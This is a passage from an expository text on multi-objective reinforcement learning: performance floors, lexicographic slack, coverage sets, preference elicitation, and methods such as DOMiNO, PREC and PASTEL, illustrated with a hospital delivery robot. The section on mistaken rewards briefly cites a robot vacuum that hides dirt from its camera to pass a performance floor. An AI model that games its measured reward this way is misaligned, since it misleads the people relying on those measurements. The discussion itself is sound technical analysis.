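In the main experiment, a simulated two-legged walker had to stand. With α = 0.9, the ten policies included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. Task reward followed the chosen α and stayed about the same regardless of the number of policies. Lowering α produced more variety, as expected when more policies are admissible. A second version of the diversity reward fades to zero when neighbouring policies reach a chosen distance, so the designer can set the amount of variety as well as the performance floor.

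Zahavy and colleagues also tried fixed weights on task performance and diversity. As they varied the weight, the results jumped from all diversity and no quality to the reverse, with little in between. They warn against fixing the multiplier at its final value and then solving the ordinary problem, which they say Szepesvári calls the "scalarization fallacy". The tie between B and D shows why this fails. SMERL, an earlier method, adds a fixed diversity bonus only while a policy is near-optimal. It matched DOMiNO's best trade-offs only after careful tuning, and the bonus that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

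Having several different policies helped when conditions changed a lot. The researchers altered the walker's body or its physics, or disabled two of its joints for periods of time. They ran each of the ten policies ten times, chose the best, and tested it on 40 more runs. The chosen policy did as well as a single policy trained only on the task when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large.

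These experiments measure variety and robustness, and no user judged any of the policies. Policies can vary in joint positions without differing in the ways that people care about. For example, ten hospital robots could take ten different routes and all be equally noisy. Zahavy and colleagues found that the choice of features can greatly affect which behaviours emerge. The method also doesn't aim to produce a coverage set, which would contain a best policy for every user in an assumed class. Its theory is also incomplete, because the guarantees for this kind of training require a convex problem, and maximising distance is not convex.

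DOMiNO grew out of a method that adds policies one at a time. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) first train a policy on the task alone. Each later policy must differ as much as possible from those already in the set while still reaching αP*. "Successor features" is another name for the averages ψ. The paper also explains why some methods that seem to encourage variety fail. For example, training a set to perform well under the worst possible reward need not produce variety, because a single policy can solve that problem.

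### Leaving the choice to a clinician

A designer can also leave choices open within a single policy by making it set-valued, so that it gives a set of acceptable actions in each state and a person picks one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for medicine, where several doses may offer nearly the same chance of survival but differ in side effects, cost or acceptability to the patient.

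Allowing every action whose value is within 5% of the best does not guarantee overall performance within 5% of the best, because the standard value of an action assumes that all later decisions will be optimal. If a clinician gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten successive decisions, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, is left. On a test problem where an agent crosses a frozen lake, this rule broke the intended limit even with a margin below 4%.

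The near-greedy rule of Tang and colleagues assumes the worst about later choices. Let V*(s) be the best achievable value from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then always getting the worst action that the policy allows. With a margin ζ, the policy allows

every action a for which Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)

The clinician can then choose any allowed action at every step and still get at least 1 − ζ times the best value, V*. The margin is proportional because a fixed loss that a healthy patient could tolerate might be devastating for a very sick one. To learn the policy, the algorithm estimates V* separately, finds which actions currently qualify in the next state, and updates Q with the worst of them. If none qualifies, it uses the best action instead.

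The rule is circular because the allowed actions determine the values, and the values determine which actions are allowed. Tang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if the system can never return to a state and no reward is negative. It can be found by working backwards from the end. If states can recur, there may be no solution, because allowing an action can lower the worst-case values used to judge it. The action then no longer qualifies, but once it is removed, the values rise and it qualifies again. In tests with recurring states, the algorithm was stable when both the discount factor and the margin were small, and became unstable when either was large. Recording the time in the state would prevent recurrence but add many more states.

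Tang and colleagues then applied the method to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy could recommend any of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. With a 5% margin, half the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients had more options on average.

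The loss in estimated value depended on the statistical method. One method gave 84.3, compared with 91.6 for the single best policy, a loss of 8%. The other gave 89.7 and 92.2, a loss of about 3%. Both results come from past records, not from treating patients, and Tang and colleagues caution that such estimates have serious limitations. Their proof also does not cover this application, because states can recur and some rewards are negative. The application shows that near-equivalent treatments are common under this reward, but did not test whether clinicians or patients chose well among them.

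### Priorities with slack

A third way to protect performance is to rank the objectives. Under a lexicographic ordering, the second objective matters only between policies that tie on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. For the robot, giving punctuality strict priority selects A, the policy with the worst preference score, so this ordering is too rigid for most users. Shakerinava and colleagues give lexicographic ordering an axiomatic basis, but they accept that it suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

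Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relax the ordering with slack, a limited loss on the first objective that the system may accept to improve the second. They also let the order depend on the situation. In their example, a car can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time but may give up to ten seconds to reach roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. On a map of Boston, the planned routes were direct for an alert driver and longer but more automated for a tired one.

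There may be no single set of weights that reproduces such a policy. In a four-state example from Wray and colleagues, one pair of states requires a weight of exactly one third on the first objective, and another pair requires exactly two thirds. In tests on road networks from ten cities, their planner running on an ordinary processor took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum.

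Their method lets each decision lose up to (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack and γ is the discount factor. If every decision uses its full allowance, the discounted losses add up to δ. With γ = 0.9 and ten seconds of slack, each decision may lose one second. This rules out a single detour that adds four seconds, even though the whole journey would stay within the limit. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that these allowances are generally too tight for users' preferences.

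*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead applies the slack to complete policies in its definition, which keeps every policy within ε of the best on the first objective and then optimises the second among those that remain. With two objectives and ε = (1 − α)P*, this is the same as the performance floor. A slack of 0.10 selects B for the robot, just as a floor of 0.90 does. Conversely, *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) credits Pineda and colleagues with showing that a constrained problem can be rewritten as a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack.

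*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of objective, so the first priority can be the worst single cost on a journey rather than the total. The planner has to include the worst cost so far in its state, and it allows a small tolerance at each level before moving to the next objective. A hospital could use this to limit the longest delay to any one delivery, which an average would hide.

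### Whether the floor is arbitrary

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to choose the floor, often without a good reason for the number. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that follows social norms and acknowledges that the system's thresholds "may be somewhat arbitrary". *LPPG-RL* (2025) reports that earlier lexicographic methods need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Its own method avoids thresholds by restricting how training may change the policy for each lower-priority objective. That removes some tuning, but a user who would accept a little lateness for a lot of quiet still has to indicate how much lateness is acceptable.

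The choice of policy is sensitive to the robot's floor, since raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 replaces C with B. But the consequences are milder than with weights, where a similarly small change replaced B with D. A floor of 0.70 rules out any policy that averages less than 0.70. The floor is also in units that the hospital understands, so the hospital can base it on the record of its human porters or on how long blood samples keep, whereas it has no comparable reference point for a preference weight.

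A floor set as a percentage of the best performance is harder to justify. If the best available robot delivers half its loads on time, 90% of the best is only 45%. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In the sepsis study, a value of 92 corresponds to 96% survival if we ignore discounting. A 5% margin would allow the value to fall to 87.4, or 93.7% survival. If death scored zero instead of −100, the same margin would allow survival to fall to 91.2%. The choice of zero doesn't affect which policy is best, but here it roughly doubles the extra deaths that a 5% margin permits. An absolute floor on survival would avoid this.

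A mistaken task reward does more harm when there is a performance floor, because the floor wrongly excludes policies and users' preferences cannot bring them back. Suppose C is slower because it carries blood samples more gently, and the task score counts only punctuality. A floor of 0.90 removes C before any nurse sees it. A mistaken reward can also score bad policies too highly and let them through. The robot vacuum that hides dirt from its camera would pass any performance floor based on what the camera records.

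In the sepsis study, the learned policy rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to giving neither for some patients. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference to survival. If so, the two options do earn nearly the same reward, but they differ greatly for a patient or a family. A clinician would notice the difference here, but near-optimal policies can be hard to audit when there are many states.

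Designers can reduce the risk by setting floors on several measures, such as punctuality, intact samples and distance from patients. Each floor removes more candidates, and eventually none may be left. If the hospital requires at least 0.90 on the task and 0.65 on the preference, none of the five robot policies or their mixtures qualifies, because the best preference score available at a task score of 0.90 is 0.64. The hospital must then decide which requirement to relax, and by how much.

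## Preparing a policy for every trade-off before asking the user

A designer who uses a weighted sum or a performance floor has to set the weights or the floor before training starts. If the hospital then changes its mind, the designer has to retrain the policy, which can take hours or days. Nurses will not wait that long between questions. In a third approach, the designer first computes a best policy for every plausible user, then asks the actual user what she wants.

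*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes two situations that call for preparing a policy for every trade-off in advance. In the first, the objectives have weights, but nobody knows them yet. A public transport operator wants short journeys and little pollution, and it pays for pollution with credits whose price changes constantly. Replanning the whole network every day may be infeasible, but the operator can plan once for all possible prices and look up the right plan each morning. In the second, nobody can state the weights at all. A new railway line would speed up journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and the committee can't say how much the view is worth. It can still choose from a set of finished plans. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

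### Which policies the set must contain

The prepared policies should form a coverage set. If u(π, w) is the utility of policy π to a user with weights w, then for every possible w the set must include a policy π with

u(π, w) ≥ u(π′, w) for every available policy π′

The set therefore depends on what the designer assumes about users. If every user of the hospital robot has linear weights, A, B and D are enough, because each is best for some preference weight w and C is best for none. Researchers call this a convex coverage set. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* suggests that the linear assumption is most natural when each objective is a resource with a market price.

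If the designer assumes only that utility rises with each score, the set must also include C, which some of these users would choose. Researchers call this larger set a Pareto coverage set. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining, in which two sites each yield one mineral and a third yields smaller quantities of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies customers for both minerals, even though no pair of prices would make it the most profitable.

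Randomisation can make C unnecessary again. Roijers and colleagues conclude that when policies may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough for any user whose utility rises with the average scores, because mixtures of its policies can reach average scores between those of the individual policies. The user who judges a policy by the lower of its two scores no longer needs C if she looks at long-run averages, because running B on 63% of days and D on the rest gives her about 0.75 on both scores, which beats C's 0.70. She still needs C if she judges each day separately.

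Better information about users makes the set smaller. A policy is worth keeping only if it is best for at least one reward the designer considers possible. A hospital that knows its staff's weights lie between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore needs only B, which is best for weights from 0.091 to 0.579. The set can also depend on where the system starts, so moving the robot's dock to another wing might require a new set even if nobody's preferences have changed.

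### Finding the right policy with two questions

Once A, B and D are ready, the designer can find the best one for a user with linear weights in at most two comparisons. The designer first asks her to choose between B and D. If she prefers D, her weight is above 0.579, which also rules out A. If she prefers B, the designer then asks her to choose between A and B. With two objectives, policies can always be ordered by the weights they suit, so each question can halve the candidates, and ten questions would be enough for a thousand policies.

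*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) also starts with a coverage set produced by an algorithm, then limits the search for the user's favourite to mixtures of the policies in that set.

The linear assumption reduces the number of comparisons needed. Without it, we can't infer anything about C from a preference for B over D, and finding the best of the four policies takes three comparisons. Errors also matter more when there are so few questions. A user who weights the two scores equally values D as much as C, so with the error rate assumed earlier she picks D over B about one time in three, and that single error gives the hospital a robot that is usually late.

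### A policy on the front may still be incompetent

The designer has to include D in the convex coverage set because it is the best policy for some users, even though it makes 60% of its deliveries late. Even the robot that never leaves its dock would be on the Pareto front if the preference score counted disturbances avoided and D disturbed at least one patient.

Applying a performance floor first would remove such policies and change which of the others the convex coverage set needs. With a floor of 0.65 and no randomisation, the set becomes A, B and C. C is then the quietest policy available, and it scores highest for every weight above 0.714. Sets of varied near-optimal policies, such as DOMiNO's, also exclude D if the floor is high enough.

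### Building the set one policy at a time

When there are millions of policies, the designer can't compare all their scores directly, so she needs a way to find the few that matter. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) explains that a finite set of policies is enough if preferences are linear. Optimistic linear support is an algorithm that finds such a set. It repeatedly picks a weight, solves the ordinary single-reward problem for that weight, and uses the result to choose the next weight.

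For the robot, each policy's weighted score is a straight line when plotted against w. The upper edge of these lines is the best score among the policies found so far, and the weights where this edge changes slope are called corner weights. The algorithm starts at the extremes and finds A at w = 0 and D at w = 1. Their lines cross at w = 0.4, so that is the first corner weight.

The algorithm decides which corner to try first by calculating how much a new policy could improve the score at each one. The true best score is also the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so between two weights that the algorithm has already solved, the best score can't rise above the line joining their scores. The algorithm uses that line as an optimistic bound on the score a new policy could reach.

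| Weight tried | Best score so far | Optimistic bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | finds A |
| 1 | – | – | finds D |
| 0.400 | 0.640 | 1.000 | finds B, which scores 0.810 |
| 0.579 | 0.747 | 0.867 | no improvement |
| 0.091 | 0.918 | 0.957 | no improvement |

Adding B's line removes the corner at 0.4 and creates two new ones, where it crosses the lines of D and A. The algorithm tries 0.579 first because the possible gain is larger there. When neither corner yields an improvement, the set is complete, because if a missing policy's line rose above the upper edge, it would do so at a corner or an extreme. The algorithm never finds C, and this is correct for users with linear weights.

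The bound also lets the designer stop early. After the fourth step, no missing policy could improve any user's score by more than about 0.04, so a hospital that considers this negligible can skip the fifth step.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies a version of this algorithm in which a neural network learns the policy for each weight. This weakens the guarantee, because training may not find the best policy. If training falls short at a corner, the algorithm wrongly treats the set of policies as complete.

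### One network for all weights

A designer can also train a single network that takes the user's weights as an input and behaves accordingly. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, do this with a non-linear utility:

u = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(Iᵢ − fᵢ)/τ)

Here fᵢ is the policy's score on objective i, Iᵢ is a target at least as high as any achievable score, and τ controls the smoothing. When τ is close to zero, the utility is the negative of the largest weighted shortfall from the targets. With equal weights and targets of 1, the largest unweighted shortfalls are 0.90 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.60 for D. C therefore has the highest utility, though it never ranks first under a weighted sum.

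Kubo and colleagues allow randomised policies. This removes the dents in the front, but weighted sums still cause sudden jumps, such as the one from B to D. They prove that with their utility, every setting of positive weights has exactly one best combination of scores, and every Pareto-optimal combination is best for some setting. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights produces at most a proportionally small change in the scores. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, not the neural network.

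In experiments on eight tasks, they ranked six methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates. Their method averaged a rank of 1.75, compared with 4.25 for a network trained on weighted sums. On expected utility, which is closer to what users care about, the average ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, each with a margin of error of about half a rank. The method clearly covers the Pareto front better, but the evidence that users would be better off is weak.

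### Learning the weights and solving afterwards

The designer doesn't need to store a policy for every user if she can compute one quickly after learning the user's weights. Shao and colleagues assume she can, because their decision process is fully known. They prepare at most one policy per objective and use these policies only to measure the user's weights.

For the hospital robot, the algorithm first computes policies A and D, each the best for one objective, and asks the user which she prefers. If she weights the two scores equally, A is worth 0.55 to her and D is worth 0.70, so she chooses D, which becomes the benchmark. The algorithm then looks for policies whose scores point in directions that the chosen policies do not yet cover, and here it picks A.

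Her answer shows that D is better than A, but not by how much. To find out, the algorithm asks her to compare A with a robot that runs D on some fraction of days and stays in its dock on the others. The idle robot is worth nothing to her, so running D on 79% of days is worth 0.79 × 0.70, or about 0.55 to her. A binary search finds this fraction, which is the point where she can no longer tell the two options apart. If w₁ and w₂ are her weights on the task and the preference, then

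w₁ + 0.1w₂ ≈ 0.79(0.4w₁ + w₂)

which means that the weights are about equal. The algorithm then solves the decision problem with these weights and recommends B.

With k objectives and a user who can't distinguish policies whose utilities differ by ε or less, the number of comparisons is at most of the order of

k log(k/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives therefore slightly more than doubles this limit. The guarantee on the final policy is less reassuring. In the better of two versions, the possible loss in utility is of the order of k^(13/6) ε^(1/3), so halving it requires a user who can detect differences eight times smaller, and asking more questions doesn't improve that ability.

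Users can't easily compare policies written as long tables of states and actions, so Shao and colleagues also describe each policy by a few complete runs. For k objectives, a weighted average of at most k + 1 runs can exactly match the policy's expected total on every objective. For example, a commuter might compare driving, which takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise, with taking the underground, which always takes an hour. Randomly sampled runs could easily leave out rare crashes, and a user who cares only about safety would then see no difference between a safe car and a dangerous one. To find suitable runs efficiently, the algorithm extends a few partial runs one step at a time and reduces them to k + 1 after each step.

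### Many users and few policies

Sometimes an organisation can deploy only a limited number of policies. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US regulations require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A separate policy for each patient would multiply this work. The paper's method, PREC, divides users into a chosen number of groups and trains one policy for each group.

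Each user labels short clips of robot behaviour as good or bad. PREC first trains a shared network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains her labels and retraining each group's model. The retraining uses mainly the group's own labels, but gives everyone else's a small weight so that a small group's model doesn't overfit.

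The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, each with hidden weights on three features such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 clips for two of the robots and 100 for the others. Without label noise, three or five policies produced higher average satisfaction than either one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user. Separate policies did worse because 50 or 100 labels are too few to learn one person's preferences reliably. The worst-off 30% of users also did better with three or five policies. These advantages largely persisted when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

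A small set of policies can still serve some users badly. On the four-legged Ant robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30% of users. PREC does not guarantee each user her best policy, as a coverage set does. Its rewards also come entirely from the users' labels, so it has no safeguard for task performance if the labels don't reflect it.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that some users are also hard to serve because their reward is difficult to optimise, even when the system has learned it accurately. Their method, CurriPO, keeps every policy it trains and tests them all on each user's reward model. It then picks the worst-served user among those for whom some policy already meets a minimum standard, and continues training from the policy that suits that user best. Finally, each user gets the policy that scores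 highest on their own reward model. With 12 scripted users, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative. Training took 1.1 hours, compared with 2.6 for the fastest alternative, so preparing policies for many users together can be faster than training for each one separately.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) prepare reward components in advance instead of policies. Their method, P3L, takes comparisons from a crowd and represents each as the difference between the preferred run and the rejected one. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few questions, which determine how much weight each direction gets in her reward, and the system trains a policy for that reward. She still has to wait for this training,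 which a set of policies prepared in advance would avoid.

In one test, Kalra and colleagues ran P3L in a simulated kitchen where each user wanted the robot to do one task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. They ran it both with anonymous comparisons and with records of who gave each answer.

| Possible tasks | Choices predicted, anonymous (%) | Task success, anonymous (%) | Choices predicted, identities known (%) | Task success, identities known (%) |
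|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4 | 33.4 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 24.3 | 84.1 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 78.4 | 66.1 |

With four possible tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72% of users' choices correctly, but its policies completed the desired task less than 5% of the time. Knowing the annotators' identities improved prediction by six points but raised task success to 66%. A system can therefore predict users' preferences fairly well and still fail to produce a competent policy.

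### Too many objectives, or the wrong ones

Critics object that prepared sets grow quickly with the number of objectives. If a designer tries every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 combinations, three require 66, five require 1,001 and ten require 92,378. In the kitchen results, performance also falls as the range of possible wishes grows, although those results concern learned rewards rather than a stored set of policies.

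The problem is smaller than it looks from these counts, because one policy is often best for many combinations. For the hospital robot, policy B is best for almost half the range of weights. Hayes and colleagues note that the Pareto front often contains infinitely many policies, especially when policies can randomise, while a coverage set can be much smaller. A designer can shrink the coverage set further by ruling out implausible weights or accepting a small loss. Training one network for all weights avoids storing many policies, but the network still has to learn all the behaviours. Shao and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a coverage set, as long as users have linear weights and a new decision problem can be solved quickly.

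A harder objection to answer is that the set covers only the properties the designer listed beforehand. Suppose the engineers prepare A, B and D, and the safety officer then explains that she needs a small decision tree. E would suit her, but the engineers have already discarded it, so they can't find the policy she wants by asking her about A, B and D. They could have listed tree size and everything else somebody might care about from the start, but each added property tends to make the set larger.

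Learning the objectives from a crowd helps in some cases. Kalra and colleagues also tested P3L on users whose goals were missing from the training data. After 30 comparisons from each new user, the anonymous version predicted 94% of choices in a task where a robot arm reaches for targets and 78% in a driving task. But P3L learns only from recorded behaviour, and two robots can behave identically even if one uses a tree of fifteen nodes and the other a tree of five hundred. The recordings would not show the safety officer's preference, so the engineers would have to hear it from her and then make new policies.

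## Alternating questions to the user with the making of new policies

There is no practical limit to the number of small decision trees the engineers could prepare for the safety officer, because each branch can test any of the robot's readings against any threshold. Nobody would want most of these trees. In a fourth approach, the system makes policies while questioning the user. It asks her to compare two policies, revises its estimate of what she wants, makes new policies that suit that estimate, and asks her about those.

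Milani and colleagues point out that most research on learning preferences ranks things that already exist, such as films, because the learner can't make new ones to suit the user. But a learner can make new policies, so it doesn't need to restrict the user to the ones it started with.

Each answer also shows where to search next. Suppose the officer prefers E, which has the smallest tree, to the more punctual B. The engineers then know that size matters a lot to her, and they can use their computing time on small trees instead of on every trade-off. If they find a tree almost as small as E's and almost as punctual as B's, they can ask her to compare it with E and learn how much punctuality she would give up for a tree a few nodes smaller.

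### Early methods

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, developed the idea for swarms of small robots. The designer of a swarm knows what the robots should achieve together but not how each one should behave, so she can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. But she can usually tell which of two attempts was better. In their method, a robot runs a policy and the designer ranks it against earlier ones. The system then learns a score that fits her rankings and uses it to search for the next policy to run.

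The score depends on what the robot senses and does, not on its neural network's parameters, because a tiny change to the parameters can completely change the robot's behaviour. The system groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and scores each policy with a weighted sum of the shares of time it spends in each cluster. A cluster that no ranked policy has visited has a weight of zero, so time spent there adds nothing to the score. To encourage exploration, Akrour and colleagues add a bonus for policies that differ from the earlier ones.

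Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze with short-range sensors. A program stood in for the designer and ranked a policy higher if it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot succeeded after demonstrating 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly without learning a score. When two robots had to explore an area together, the learned score cut the number of demonstrations to about a tenth. Akrour and colleagues note that random policies are usually uninteresting and therefore hard to rank, so they chose two starting policies that encountered many different situations. This choice made little difference after the first few rounds.

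A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of which policy to show next. For each candidate policy, its rule goes through all the weights consistent with the user's answers so far, and under each it takes the utility of the candidate or of the best policy already shown, whichever is higher. It then picks the candidate for which the average of these utilities is highest.

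Suppose the hospital's user likes B best so far, and her preference weight w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. C and D both have an average utility of 0.70, below B's 0.775. Showing her C would be pointless because B is better at both weights. D is worse than B if w is 0.3 but better if w is 0.7, where D's utility is 0.82 and B's is 0.705. If she compares B with D and keeps the one she prefers, her expected utility is about 0.83, so the rule selects D.

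Akrour and colleagues tested an approximation of this rule on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. A program again answered the comparisons, and about 15 were enough in each problem to match a method that had received a complete expert demonstration.

*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) puts the questions inside the algorithm that solves the decision problem. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state by finding the action with the highest total of immediate reward and later value. In the interactive version, the algorithm is given the order of the rewards but not their sizes, and it asks the user whenever it can't determine which of two actions is better.

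Suppose the hospital ranks a late delivery lowest, a punctual but noisy one next, and a punctual and quiet one highest. We can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, which leaves only r, the reward for a noisy delivery, unknown. If one action leads to one late and one quiet delivery, and another leads to two noisy ones, the algorithm has to ask the user which is better. If the user prefers the first action, then 1 ≥ 2r, so r is at most 0.5. The algorithm can then infer that one late and two quiet deliveries are better than three noisy ones, because their total reward is 2, while 3r is at most 1.5.

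Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, but this can still be more than a person will answer. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) needed about 189 questions to solve a 90-state problem of allocating computing resources, and about 170 for a problem of prompting a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands.

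They cut these numbers to 66 and 71. More than half of the reduction came from waiting until the algorithm had worked out every option in a state before asking about any, since a third option sometimes beats both options it would have asked about. The rest came from asking the most informative questions first and tolerating small errors in the early rounds. When Gilbert and colleagues waited three rounds before asking, a random problem with 50 states took only about 25 questions, but the number of options the algorithm has to track can then grow very quickly.

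### How PASTEL works

PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning) applies the alternating approach to decision trees. Milani and colleagues call it the first algorithm to use preference feedback to train interpretable policies, which people can read. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had already learned trees from users' preferences, including some from real people, but those trees represent the reward function, not the policy.

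PASTEL first trains an expert policy on the task reward alone. It then runs VIPER, an existing method for training a decision tree to imitate an expert, with several limits on tree depth. All the trees that VIPER generates, not just the best one, form the initial population.

Next, it computes a feature vector for each tree. In the experiments, the features are the tree's return, its depth, its number of leaves, and a yes-or-no property such as whether it tests a particular sensor reading. Because PASTEL treats utility as a weighted sum of these features, it has only four weights to learn, however many trees it makes. It keeps an ensemble of different guesses about these weights (three in the experiments) and revises all of them after each answer.

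Each round begins with a Pareto filter, which removes every tree that another tree dominates. If one tree is better than another on every feature, the user's choice between them doesn't show how she trades the features off.

PASTEL then chooses which two of the remaining trees to ask about. For each pair, it calculates how each guess in the ensemble would change if the user preferred the first tree, and how it would change if she preferred the second. It picks the pair for which the two revised guesses differ most in direction, on average over the ensemble. Such pairs tend to have very different features that the current weights do not clearly rank.

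When the user answers, PASTEL updates each guess by logistic regression. If f and f′ are the feature vectors of the two trees and w is a guess at the weights, the update is

w ← w + α(o − p)(f − f′)

Here o is 1 if she chose the first tree and 0 if she chose the second, p is the probability under the current guess that she would choose the first, and α is the learning rate, which scales the step. The guess therefore changes most when her answer is unexpected.

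In a numerical example of an update, each of the hospital robot's trees has a task score, a preference score and a smallness score, where 1 is the smallest possible tree. Tree E scores (0.60, 0.50, 0.90) and tree B scores (0.95, 0.60, 0.20). One guess at the officer's weights is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

1. The difference between E and B is (−0.35, −0.10, 0.70).
2. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives −0.14 − 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.04, so the guess slightly favours E.
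3. The predicted probability that she chooses E is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.04)), or 0.51.
4. She chooses E, so o − p = 0.49. With α = 0.5, PASTEL adds 0.245 times the difference to the weights.
5. The new weights are about (0.31, 0.28, 0.47).

Smallness now counts most. The predicted probability that she would choose E again has risen to only 0.55, because a single answer is weak evidence. If she had chosen B, the weights would have become (0.49, 0.33, 0.12), and punctuality would have counted most. The question is useful because its two possible answers lead to very different searches.

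PASTEL then makes new trees. A tree's structure, unlike a neural network's weights, can't be adjusted in small continuous steps, so PASTEL uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and alters members of a population. It runs a separate search for each guess and scores every tree by its weighted sum of features under that guess. In each generation, it picks a few trees at random and takes the best as a parent. It may swap branches between two parents, then alters the resulting trees by changing a test or action at random, rebuilding a branch by imitation, or replacing a branch with a single action.

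Cutting some branches from B's tree might produce a new tree F with scores of (0.85, 0.55, 0.80). With the updated weights, F is worth about 0.80, E 0.75 and B 0.56. F can then appear in the next question, and the officer's answer can confirm or contradict this predicted ranking. After the last question, PASTEL recommends the tree that ranks first under the most guesses.

Making new policies has to be fast if a person is waiting between questions. The slow part is measuring the return of each new tree, because the tree has to be run many times, so PASTEL concentrates these runs on some of the trees. A session of 20 questions took about five minutes, or about 15 seconds per question. That would be tolerable for a nurse, but Milani and colleagues measured it on small test problems, and a hospital simulation would probably run more slowly.

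### What the experiments found

Milani and colleagues used two environments in which a decision tree can achieve the best possible return. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In PotholeWorld, it chooses between three lanes to avoid potholes. They simulated 35 users in each environment and ran each user three times, with 20 questions per run in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld.

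The experiments compared PASTEL with two baselines. The first, VIPER, ignores preferences and outputs the tree with the highest return. The second, Randomized Dueling Preference Selection, repeatedly asks the user to compare their current favourite tree with a randomly chosen one and keeps the winner. It doesn't estimate the user's weights or make new trees.

The researchers measured alignment, the recommended tree's utility under the user's true weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the top of the scale by running the same kind of evolutionary search with the true weights. PASTEL scored 0.977 in PotholeWorld and 0.987 in CartPole, well above both baselines. Scores this close to 1 mean that PASTEL lost little by having to learn the weights, but they don't show whether a different search would have found better trees.

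To find out which parts of PASTEL matter, Milani and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new policies | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then one search | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Questions chosen at random | 0.971 | 0.988 |

Making new policies clearly helped, especially in CartPole, where choosing only from the initial trees lowered performance by ten points. The method of choosing questions hardly mattered, since random questions worked about as well.

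Asking all the questions first, instead of alternating, made no difference in CartPole but cut the score by 26 points in PotholeWorld. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial trees in CartPole were varied enough to reveal what the user wanted. In PotholeWorld, the initial trees included few good policies, so the user compared poor ones in all 40 questions, and the final search relied on a worse estimate of her weights.

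This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The version without new policies scored 0.935. It also asked only about the initial trees, so its estimates of the weights should have been about as good as those of the version that asked all its questions first. Yet choosing among the initial trees worked much better than searching for new ones.

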